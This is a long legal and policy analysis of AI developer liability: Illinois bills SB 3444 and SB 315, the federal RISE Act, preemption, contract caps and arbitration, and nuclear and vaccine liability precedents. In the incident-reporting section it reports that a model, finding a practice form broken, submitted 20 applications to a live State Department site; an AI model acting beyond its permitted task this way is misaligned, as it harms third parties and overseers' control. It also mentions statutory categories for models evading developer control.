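Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Its immunity applies only to "critical harm", which the bill defines by size and cause.

The harm must include death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm by one of two routes. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. The second route comes close to the loss-of-control scenarios that worry people who see AI as an existential danger.

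A developer would lose the immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If a company's own tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making nerve gas, and the company released it without safeguards anyway, a court might well call that reckless. If the company missed the danger because its tests were sloppy, it was probably only negligent, and the bill would protect it. The phrase "shall not be held liable" isn't limited to negligence, so it would also bar strict liability claims.

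In return, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol that summarizes how it tests for critical harms, sets risk thresholds, reduces the risks it finds and protects its unreleased models from theft. It would also have to publish a transparency report on each new model, with a summary of the test results. The developer could black out trade secrets in both documents.

These conditions are weak. The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards. On outside testing, the protocol has to cover only "whether and how" the developer will use third parties, so a developer could state that it won't use any. The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only before the model's release. If it later ignored its own plan for monitoring misuse, it would keep the immunity unless its conduct was reckless. This gap is serious because a developer may not learn how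 people misuse a model until after its release.

A developer is exempt even from the duty to publish if it doesn't reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially, in its capabilities or critical risks, from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

The bill would also treat a developer as compliant if it takes one of three other routes. A developer that already has a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency test its models and release information about the results for those available to the public. The third route is to comply with another state's substantially similar safety framework.

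It makes sense to spare a company from writing nearly the same document for several governments, but the federal route requires only that the agency can test the models, not that the models do well. The bill also treats a developer that takes the European or federal route as having complied with the whole immunity subsection, including the condition that it did not act intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, that could protect a reckless developer. A court would probably reject this reading, but victims would first have to argue against it.

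Finally, the whole act, including its immunity, would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A federal law that required safety plans but did not mention lawsuits would therefore allow these claims in Illinois courts again. Developers that relied on the Illinois immunity would have a strong reason to seek immunity in the federal law too.

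### Ninety-nine deaths or a hundred

Suppose a developer is careless and its model enables a chemical weapon that kills 99 people, seriously injures nobody else, and does little property damage. The immunity does not apply, and every family can sue for negligence. If each death causes $6 million in losses, the same as for the patient in the hospital example, the developer faces claims worth $594 million. If one more person dies, the bill bars all 100 claims.

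The table shows how the bill would treat this and other cases. It assumes that the developer was negligent but not reckless, met the bill's conditions and faces claims under Illinois law.

| Event | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| A chemical weapon kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else | No |
| The same weapon kills 100 people | Yes |
| The same weapon kills 60 people and seriously injures 40 | Yes |
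| The same weapon kills one person and does $1 billion in property damage | Yes for the property claims, unclear for the death |
| A hacker uses a model to cut a hospital's power, seriously injuring 400 patients | No, because a human directed the attack and used none of the listed weapons |
| An AI agent carries out the same attack with no meaningful human intervention | Yes, if the attack would be a crime when committed by a human |

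SB 3444 would give a developer facing 99 claims a reason to look for another victim, because a 100th could trigger the bill's liability shield. The developer could try to add up victims of separate attacks, since the bill doesn't require them all to come from a single incident. The bill also doesn't define serious injury, so if a survivor with minor injuries got much worse months later, the other 99 claims could fail.

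In the bill's favor, the threshold is so high that most people injured by AI could still sue. None of the deaths behind the current suits against OpenAI would come close to meeting it. The immunity would also apply mainly to claims under Illinois law, so people injured elsewhere could often sue under their own state's law. Even in Illinois, the immunity might not have survived a challenge, because the state's Supreme Court has struck down caps on damages as violations of the state constitution.

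### The arguments over SB 3444

OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The company also said it supports greater transparency and risk reduction in safety protocols. It pointed to its work with California and New York lawmakers on safety frameworks that penalize noncompliance, and said it hoped state laws would inform a national one.

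Supporters could add that few companies could pay for a disaster on this scale, so fear of a ruinous verdict might keep a useful model off the market without making anyone more careful. Published safety plans also give outsiders something to check.

The argument about ruinous verdicts supports some limit on liability, but SB 3444 would have left victims with nothing from a negligent developer. It didn't require developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund. The transparency argument is even weaker, because a legislature can require safety plans without offering immunity in exchange, as shown by the state frameworks with penalties that OpenAI itself cited.

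Anthropic objected that the bill would give developers a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the shield, since reckless developers would remain liable. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, another Illinois bill, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

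Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar "very low". She said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter legally when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer caused harm intentionally. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts haven't yet applied to frontier AI. But the bill would also have been more lenient than ordinary negligence law, which does apply. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

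The experts Munis interviewed in April expected the bill to fail. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The history lists no vote.

### The law Illinois passed instead

WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he said Illinois had chosen guardrails over letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people.

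SB 315 deals with prevention and reporting. Its text before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It covers much the same dangers as SB 3444, including weapons and AI systems that act without human oversight, and adds models that evade their developer's control. But it uses the threshold to decide when developers have extra duties, not when victims lose their claims, as SB 3444 did.

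The final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks and hire independent auditors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

SB 315 contains no liability shield. Under Section 30, its duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Because of this fairly clear savings clause, an injured person can still sue for negligence even if the developer obeyed every part of the law.

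The law doesn't give her a new claim either, because under Section 25 it creates no private right to sue over violations. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce it instead. She could still try to use a violation as evidence of negligence. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption alone wouldn't stop a judge from ordering a developer to hand over its own copies in a lawsuit.

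The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. These sums are very small next to the $594 million in claims from the 99 deaths. For a company of this size, lawsuits remain a much larger financial threat than the fines, so it matters a great deal that SB 315 did not limit them.

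### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill by Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer when a "learned professional" uses its AI product to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, have specialized training and a license, owe clients a duty of care, and use independent judgment. The bill defines developers broadly enough to include a company that merely sells another firm's AI under its own brand.

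Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool to read a scan, and the tool misses a tumor because its developer tested it carelessly. If the developer has met the bill's conditions, the patient cannot sue the developer. She can still sue the radiologist for malpractice, but would have to prove that the radiologist was careless too. If relying on the tool was reasonable, she may recover nothing.

Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data sources, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the system prompt, a hidden text that the model receives before the user's question. The developer could remove trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify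 each removal in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

These disclosures are much more demanding than those in SB 3444. The developer would also have to update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. Missing the deadline would end the immunity only if the delay caused an injury after the deadline. A patient injured ten days after the developer discovered the failure would therefore have no claim against it, unless its conduct was reckless.

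The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill would preserve state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use of the product. It would expressly preempt other state claims that fall within the immunity, so neither a state legislature nor a state constitution could restore them.

In the bill's findings, supporters argue that uncertainty about who is liable for AI errors discourages professionals from adopting useful tools, and that many AI systems reveal too little about their limitations. They also argue that professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use, which requires good information. The bill would give developers a reason to provide this information and would leave responsibility with the professional who decides how to use the tool.

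That is a reasonable argument for tools whose mistakes a professional can catch. In many states, a drug manufacturer can similarly meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. But that rule generally doesn't excuse a defective design, and the RISE Act could. The bill's definition of an error includes misleading output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", and negligence law requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable mistakes.

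The immunity also isn't limited to claims by the professional's client. If an engineer used an AI tool to design a bridge and the bridge collapsed because of the tool's error, the developer could claim immunity from lawsuits by the drivers too. The bill would do little to protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist or acted on its own, because no licensed professional would have been serving a client.

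### Shielding developers by displacing state law

Congress could also protect developers by displacing state tort law, even in a statute that never used the word "immunity". Most tort law is state law, so displacing enough of it would leave many victims without a claim.

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same models nationwide and shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. They say conflicting rules would be especially hard on small companies and could help China catch up. This is a good argument for national standards on matters like testing and disclosure, but a weaker one for blocking compensation, since carmakers also sell nationwide and still face suits under state tort law.

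In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The 99 included Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after negotiations over a compromise failed, so the opposition was smaller than the vote count.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned memo against the moratorium, reproduces a version of the moratorium's text. Under that version, no state could enforce "any law or regulation regulating" AI models or systems. An exception covered some general laws, but states could impose certain requirements on AI, including civil liability, only through a general law that treated AI the same way as non-AI systems with "comparable functions".

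The memo argues that this exception would have had no effect. Since AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine, there might be no comparable system. On this reading, the family of someone killed by an autonomous vehicle could not sue the vehicle's developer under state law or use such a lawsuit to find out what the company knew.

That is the most alarming reading of the moratorium, and it comes from an argument against it. A family could have replied that negligence law treats AI and ordinary software alike, which would have been a fairly strong argument for a navigation program and a weaker one for a chatbot acting as a therapist. The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked a state law that created strict liability only for AI developers. Its effect on ordinary negligence claims was unclear, and courts could have spent years settling it.

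The White House returned to preemption in March 2026 with a framework of recommendations for Congress. It proposed displacing unduly burdensome state AI laws while letting states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud. It also recommended that states not penalize developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. Applying that principle to tort damages would block the hospital patient's suit, because her injury came from an attacker's crime, but her claim would survive if "penalize" covered only fines. The framework had no legal force, so the outcome would depend on the statute Congress wrote.

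Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of a House bill would bar states from creating or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The quoted phrase alone should leave ordinary claims intact, because general negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI. But the ban would threaten a state law that imposed special liability on companies for how they train their models.

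A developer that met the draft's new federal duties might also argue that a state jury's verdict would upset the balance federal regulators struck. That argument succeeded in *Geier* despite a savings clause. To keep the courts open, Congress would do better to state that obeying the federal rules is not a defense to a state tort claim and that such claims don't obstruct the law's purposes.

### Who asked for a liability exemption?

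In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI labs of asking the government to excuse them from liability. He told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that they should not get an exemption or a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). In his view, the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers liable for what they build.

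The immediate background was an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for slower AI development. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The passage quoted in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) shows that he meant a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He wanted rival companies to be able to discuss safety standards without being accused of collusion.

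An antitrust waiver would not stop a suit by someone injured by a model, but it could affect the suit indirectly. If the leading companies used the waiver to agree on a safety standard, a defendant could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. That would help developers in court if the standard were low, though a high standard could help the people suing them.

OpenAI's position was almost the reverse of Anthropic's. OpenAI had supported the liability immunity in SB 3444, which Anthropic had opposed, but OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company didn't think an antitrust waiver was necessary. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head OpenAI and xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that was not a request for immunity from injury claims.

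Bessent repeated his accusation on television a week later, describing laboratories that warn of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then ask for "a liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *Scott Bessent*). This description combines an Anthropic researcher's risk estimate, Anthropic's antitrust request and, perhaps, OpenAI's earlier support for a state bill. No reported request from either company matches it.

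Some officials objected to the antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, saw the waiver request as an attempt to create a cartel. These concerns about competition are reasonable, and they would remain even if Anthropic accepted liability for every injury.

Bessent's more general point matters because the administration has relied on existing law instead of new safety rules. If developers faced neither regulation nor lawsuits, they would have little legal reason to be careful. But refusing an exemption doesn't make them liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough. Courts have few precedents on how careful developers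 must be, or on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that deploys its AI agent. Bessent's position fits poorly with the White House's March recommendation on misuse by third parties.

### Easier treatment for companies that report incidents

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it looked for the real one. The State Department processed none of the applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland reports that the task force warned of unspecified consequences for companies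 that did not.

A month later, the task force reportedly took a softer approach. At a closed meeting on November 12, its officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, to encourage companies to report serious incidents. They said the agencies' old standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site that relies on one anonymous official.

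*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post from the software company Emergent, says the advice was officially announced on November 14. But the task force has not published any text of the advice, and the meeting took place two days earlier.

It is also unclear who would benefit. The Chinese article and the blog post both describe protection for AI companies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes efforts to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks against them. A bank admitting that it was attacked is in a very different position from a developer admitting that its model carried out the attack. A summary by Newsroom America (2026) refers only to recommendations on "cyberattack liability", which could mean the liability of either group.

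The case for leniency is strong when regulators would otherwise learn nothing about an incident. A company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to look less closely for them or not report them, and other companies miss the warning. But a government can also require reports and penalize companies that fail to make them, as Illinois does under SB 315. Leniency makes more sense for the incident than for a failure to report it, and for an honest mistake than for recklessness.

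Even in its broadest reported form, the advice would affect only federal regulators. An agency's decision not to seek a penalty doesn't cancel an injured person's state tort claim or stop a state attorney general from suing. The next administration could also reverse the policy without a vote in Congress. A developer that reported an incident to avoid a federal fine might still have to give the same report to a plaintiff's lawyers, unless another law kept it out of court.

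## How far can contract terms protect a developer?

AI developers can use their terms of service to limit what their own customers can claim, without help from a legislature. On paper, these terms can reduce a badly injured user's claim to $100. They don't limit claims by people who never agreed to them.

### What customers agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic each have separate contracts for individuals and businesses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual ChatGPT users in most countries outside Europe, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual Claude users. Both companies provide the service "as is", so they don't promise that it is accurate or fit for any purpose. Anthropic prints this part in capitals "to make sure that you see it".

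Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build products on Claude. In the May 2025 version of its equivalent terms, OpenAI makes a limited promise that the service will match its documentation. The two contracts differ in their main terms.

| Contract | Limit on damages | Where disputes go | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is more | Arbitration, with no class actions; users can opt out within 30 days | None, unless the user is a business |
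| Anthropic, individuals | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is more | Courts in San Francisco | Any claim arising from the user's use of the service |
| OpenAI, businesses | The last 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Arbitration | Claims related to the customer's application, content or breach of the agreement |
| Anthropic, businesses | The last 12 months' fees | Arbitration, with no class actions | Claims related to the customer's data or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules |

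ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions from the January 2026 version of OpenAI's business agreement in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

### A paying user

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot and runs up $50,000 in medical bills after following its bad advice about her medication. If she has subscribed for at least a year, OpenAI's cap would limit her damages to $240 and Anthropic's to $120. With a free account, the limit would be $100 at either company.

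She has more room to argue against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under these Terms". She could say that this doesn't cover negligence, which is a claim under tort law, whereas Anthropic's cap expressly includes negligence.

OpenAI's terms also require her to use arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's decision. She could have opted out by filling out a form within 30 days of opening her account, but few people are thinking about a lawsuit that early.

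The class-action waiver means that each user must bring her own claim. This matters most when many people each lose a small amount. If a faulty shopping agent costs a million people $50 each, hardly any of them would go to arbitration. The waiver matters little to someone who has lost millions, because a lawyer may take her case by itself.

Lawyers in other industries have responded to class-action waivers by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, which can leave a company owing fees on each one. Under OpenAI's terms, if the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, a single arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together for one set of fees. A thousand claims would generate 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000.

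Children have a better chance of escaping the terms, because a minor can generally cancel a contract. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), a mother from East Texas told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. The company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100. Character.AI denied offering her $100 or asserting that limit in her case, according to Ars Technica's *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration for $100*. In response, one of her lawyers pointed to the limit in the company's terms.

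In October 2025, in what appears to be the same case, a federal magistrate judge in Texas let a minor's claims return to court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). Three months later, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle multiple families' suits. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

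OpenAI also used its terms against the family in the Raine case, citing its limit on liability and a clause stating that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", Asianet Newsable reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

The parents may have a better argument under California law, which generally lets the heirs of a minor who has died cancel a contract he made. The parents also have their own wrongful-death claim, although a valid release by the person who died can sometimes defeat such a claim.

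### A business that builds on the model

A business customer faces a similar cap but also takes on a much larger risk. Suppose the small company in the hospital example paid the developer $50,000 over the past year. If a fault in the model ruins its product, it can usually recover no more than $50,000. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps what a customer owes under its indemnity. If the patient won $6 million from the developer and no state cap applied, the developer could demand all of it from the small company, which is 120 times what the company paid for the model.

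OpenAI's indemnity is broader because it covers claims related to the customer's application, whether or not the customer did anything wrong. Anthropic's would probably apply here too, because the attacker was one of the customer's users and broke Anthropic's rules by hacking a hospital. However, it excludes claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

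The small company would have a good argument against paying. California courts generally don't read an indemnity as covering the protected party's own active negligence unless the contract clearly says so, and the patient's complaint is that the developer was careless.

The developers promise much less in return. Both agree to cover certain intellectual property claims against their business customers, but neither offers to cover injury claims. The intellectual property promise also has exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, a customer can lose protection for a model's output by disabling OpenAI's safety features.

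Both companies also make users responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf. This could be especially costly for individuals who use Anthropic's models, because its consumer indemnity has no cap. If someone's agent damaged a stranger's computer during a task, the clause, read literally, could make that person pay all the damages awarded to the stranger. A court might well refuse to enforce it that far.

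OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, is much more favorable to the customer. It omits the arbitration clause and the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI, and it removes the cap on liability for death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI had little choice about the indemnity, because federal agencies generally cannot promise to pay unlimited sums that Congress has not approved. But the agreement shows that OpenAI will accept uncapped liability for negligent injury when a customer has enough bargaining power.

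### A stranger who signed nothing

The hospital patient is in a much better position than either customer because she never agreed to a contract that limits her right to sue.

She also doesn't need a contract to bring a negligence claim, though she might once have needed one. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected a claim by a mail-coach driver who was hurt when his coach broke down, because the man responsible for maintaining it had a contract with the Postmaster General, not with the driver. New York's highest court abandoned this rule for carelessly made products in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), after a car's wooden wheel collapsed, and other states followed.

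The suits over Suzanne Adams's death involve claims on behalf of both a user and a third party. Her son used ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms, but his acceptance of them couldn't waive his mother's rights. According to The Answer San Diego, OpenAI opposed the suit by the son's estate by pointing to a separate suit in state court, an argument that didn't depend on the terms.

The small company's indemnity wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the hospital patient. It could hurt her only if neither company could pay in full, because she and the developer might then compete for the small company's remaining assets.

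Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would give contracts a larger role. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating the terms for each commercial use, so that a florist might get more generous protection than a hospital. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and participating developers would be shielded from tort claims.

Ball's system could be a sensible way for two businesses to divide foreseeable losses. But one reader replied that the main dispute is over who should pay when a careless developer injures someone it has no contract with. Under Ball's system, a bystander's compensation would depend on a bargain between two other parties, unless lawmakers set a minimum. Ball says the system probably wouldn't cover catastrophic risks on its own.

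### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

A user who accepted the terms can still ask a court not to enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose California law for their US consumer terms, so California's rules matter well beyond that state.

The leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963). When Hugo Tunkl entered a University of California hospital, he had to sign a release giving up claims for its employees' negligence. The California Supreme Court held that the release was against public policy. It considered whether the service was suitable for regulation and important to the public, whether anyone could use it, and whether the provider had much greater bargaining power. It also considered whether customers could pay more for protection against negligence, and whether they had placed themselves under the provider's control. A release can be invalid without meeting every one of these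 criteria.

Several of these points would help a chatbot user. The major chatbots are open to almost anyone, and users can't negotiate the terms or pay extra for the right to sue. But a person typing at home isn't under the developer's control the way a hospital patient is under a doctor's, and courts have often enforced releases for gyms and risky sports. The user's argument would be strongest if she depended on the chatbot for something essential, such as medical advice. OpenAI anticipates this in its service terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

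Courts are less willing to enforce liability releases and caps when the conduct is worse. In 2007, the California Supreme Court ruled in a case where a disabled 14-year-old girl had drowned at a city-run summer camp after her mother signed a release. It held that a release generally cannot cover future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from reasonable care. In 2025, the same court held that a company cannot use a damage cap to limit its liability for willful injury. A developer that skipped a single useful test might keep its cap, but a developer that ignored repeated warnings that its model was harming people might lose it.

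A court can also reject a term as unconscionable. In California, this requires some unfairness both in how the parties made the agreement and in what it provides, though more of one can make up for less of the other. Users don't negotiate a chatbot's terms, and limiting a permanently injured user to $100 is extremely one-sided. OpenAI's arbitration clause is easier to defend, because courts often treat a real chance to opt out as evidence of fairness.

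The law restricts disclaimers more strictly for physical products. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, limits on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods are presumed unconscionable, but limits on damages for commercial losses are not. Under modern product liability law, a seller's disclaimer generally cannot defeat a claim for personal injury from a defective new product.

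These rules would clearly help someone injured by a household robot. Whether they would help a chatbot user depends partly on whether software is a product or a service, which is unsettled.

The United Kingdom has a simpler rule. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies the same rule to consumer contracts. A $100 cap would not limit such a claim, even if the user had clearly agreed to it. For most other losses, the term must pass a test of reasonableness or fairness. The European Union's new product liability rules also ban contractual exclusions.

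The British ban still allows businesses to shift the cost among themselves. In *Thompson v. T Lohan* (1987), a company had hired out an excavator with a driver, and the driver's negligence killed a man. The man's widow recovered damages from the company, which then relied on an indemnity from the business that had hired the machine. The Court of Appeal enforced the indemnity because it didn't affect the widow's award.

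### Why states cannot ban arbitration clauses

An American state could copy the British rule for disclaimers and damage caps, because no general federal law protects them, but it could not do so for arbitration clauses. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration clauses in contracts involving interstate commerce enforceable, except on grounds that apply to any contract, such as fraud. OpenAI's terms invoke the Act.

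In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court read the Federal Arbitration Act very broadly. AT&T had charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. They joined a class action, although their contract required individual arbitration. California courts treated many class waivers in consumer contracts as unconscionable, on the ground that they let companies cheat large numbers of people out of small sums. The Court held 5–4 that the Act displaced this rule. The majority reasoned that class procedures would make arbitration slower and more formal, which would interfere with the Act's purpose.

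The facts of *Marmet v. Brown* (2012) are closer to those of a serious AI injury. Families in West Virginia sued nursing homes over the deaths of three relatives, and the state's highest court held that arbitration clauses signed before a negligent injury or death were unenforceable on public policy grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule because it singled out arbitration for one type of claim, but it let the state court consider whether the clauses were invalid under general contract law. A state law that banned arbitration of claims over deaths caused by AI would have the same defect as West Virginia's rule.

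A state constitution wouldn't solve the problem. In Kentucky, relatives had signed nursing-home arbitration agreements using powers of attorney that didn't specifically mention giving up the right to a jury trial. The state's highest court refused to enforce the agreements because it read the state constitution's jury right as requiring that specific mention. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act displaced this requirement too.

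State judges can still apply ordinary contract rules, as long as they don't use those rules to target arbitration. State attorneys general aren't bound by a user's agreement and can sue in court, so OpenAI's arbitration clause can't stop the eight states' suits.

Congress can change the Federal Arbitration Act at any time, and in 2022 it did so for sexual assault and sexual harassment claims. A person bringing such a claim can now choose to go to court, alone or with others, even if she agreed to arbitration before the dispute arose. A judge, rather than an arbitrator, decides whether the exception applies. The House passed the law by 335 votes to 97, and the Senate approved it by voice vote.

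Congress could create a similar exception for deaths and injuries caused by AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would bar forced arbitration and liability waivers, and void contracts that require others to indemnify a frontier developer. A state could probably enact the rules on waivers and indemnities, but it would need Congress to make the arbitration ban effective.

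## What happened when other dangerous industries were shielded?

Unlike contract terms, a statute can stop a stranger from suing. Congress has passed such statutes for nuclear power, vaccines and guns, after warnings that lawsuits could drive companies out of business. In return, it gave victims of nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries a dedicated source of compensation, but it gave victims of gun violence nothing.

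### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because a single accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Private insurers would cover the first $60 million and the government the rest.

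Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, the owner of each site buys $500 million in private insurance, at an average cost of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These two layers provide $15.5 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A 5% surcharge on the owners could add about $750 million, bringing the total to roughly $16.3 billion.

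Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners then pay $100 million per reactor, even if their plants are thousands of miles away and they did nothing wrong. They can spread the payments over several years, so some of the money could arrive late.

If the damage is $20 billion, the layers fall about $3.7 billion short, and the victims cannot sue the industry for the difference. The Act commits Congress to decide whether they need more relief, but not to provide it. Victims can't easily insure themselves either, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

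In return for the cap, the Act makes some claims easier to win. After a large enough release of radiation, the plant's owner can't argue that it took reasonable care, that the victim was careless or, within limits, that the victim sued too late. The victim still has to prove that the radiation injured her. The insurance covers theft and sabotage as well as accidents, and it pays whether the plant's owner or one of its suppliers is at fault.

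The main test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they hadn't spent. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer.

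The Act did less for people who said the radiation had made them ill. The NRC decided the release was too small to trigger the waiver of defenses. About 2,000 residents sued over cancers and other illnesses but lost, because the courts found too little evidence that they had received harmful doses. The litigation ended in 2003.

No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. It might also be too small, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has already cost several times the American limit.

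In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. Even if a future Congress let it expire, the shield would be hard to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that an expiry would affect only new reactors, because existing ones keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

### Vaccines

Congress shielded vaccine makers after some had already left the market. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Parents blamed DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for disabilities in their children. They filed only nine product liability suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in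 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

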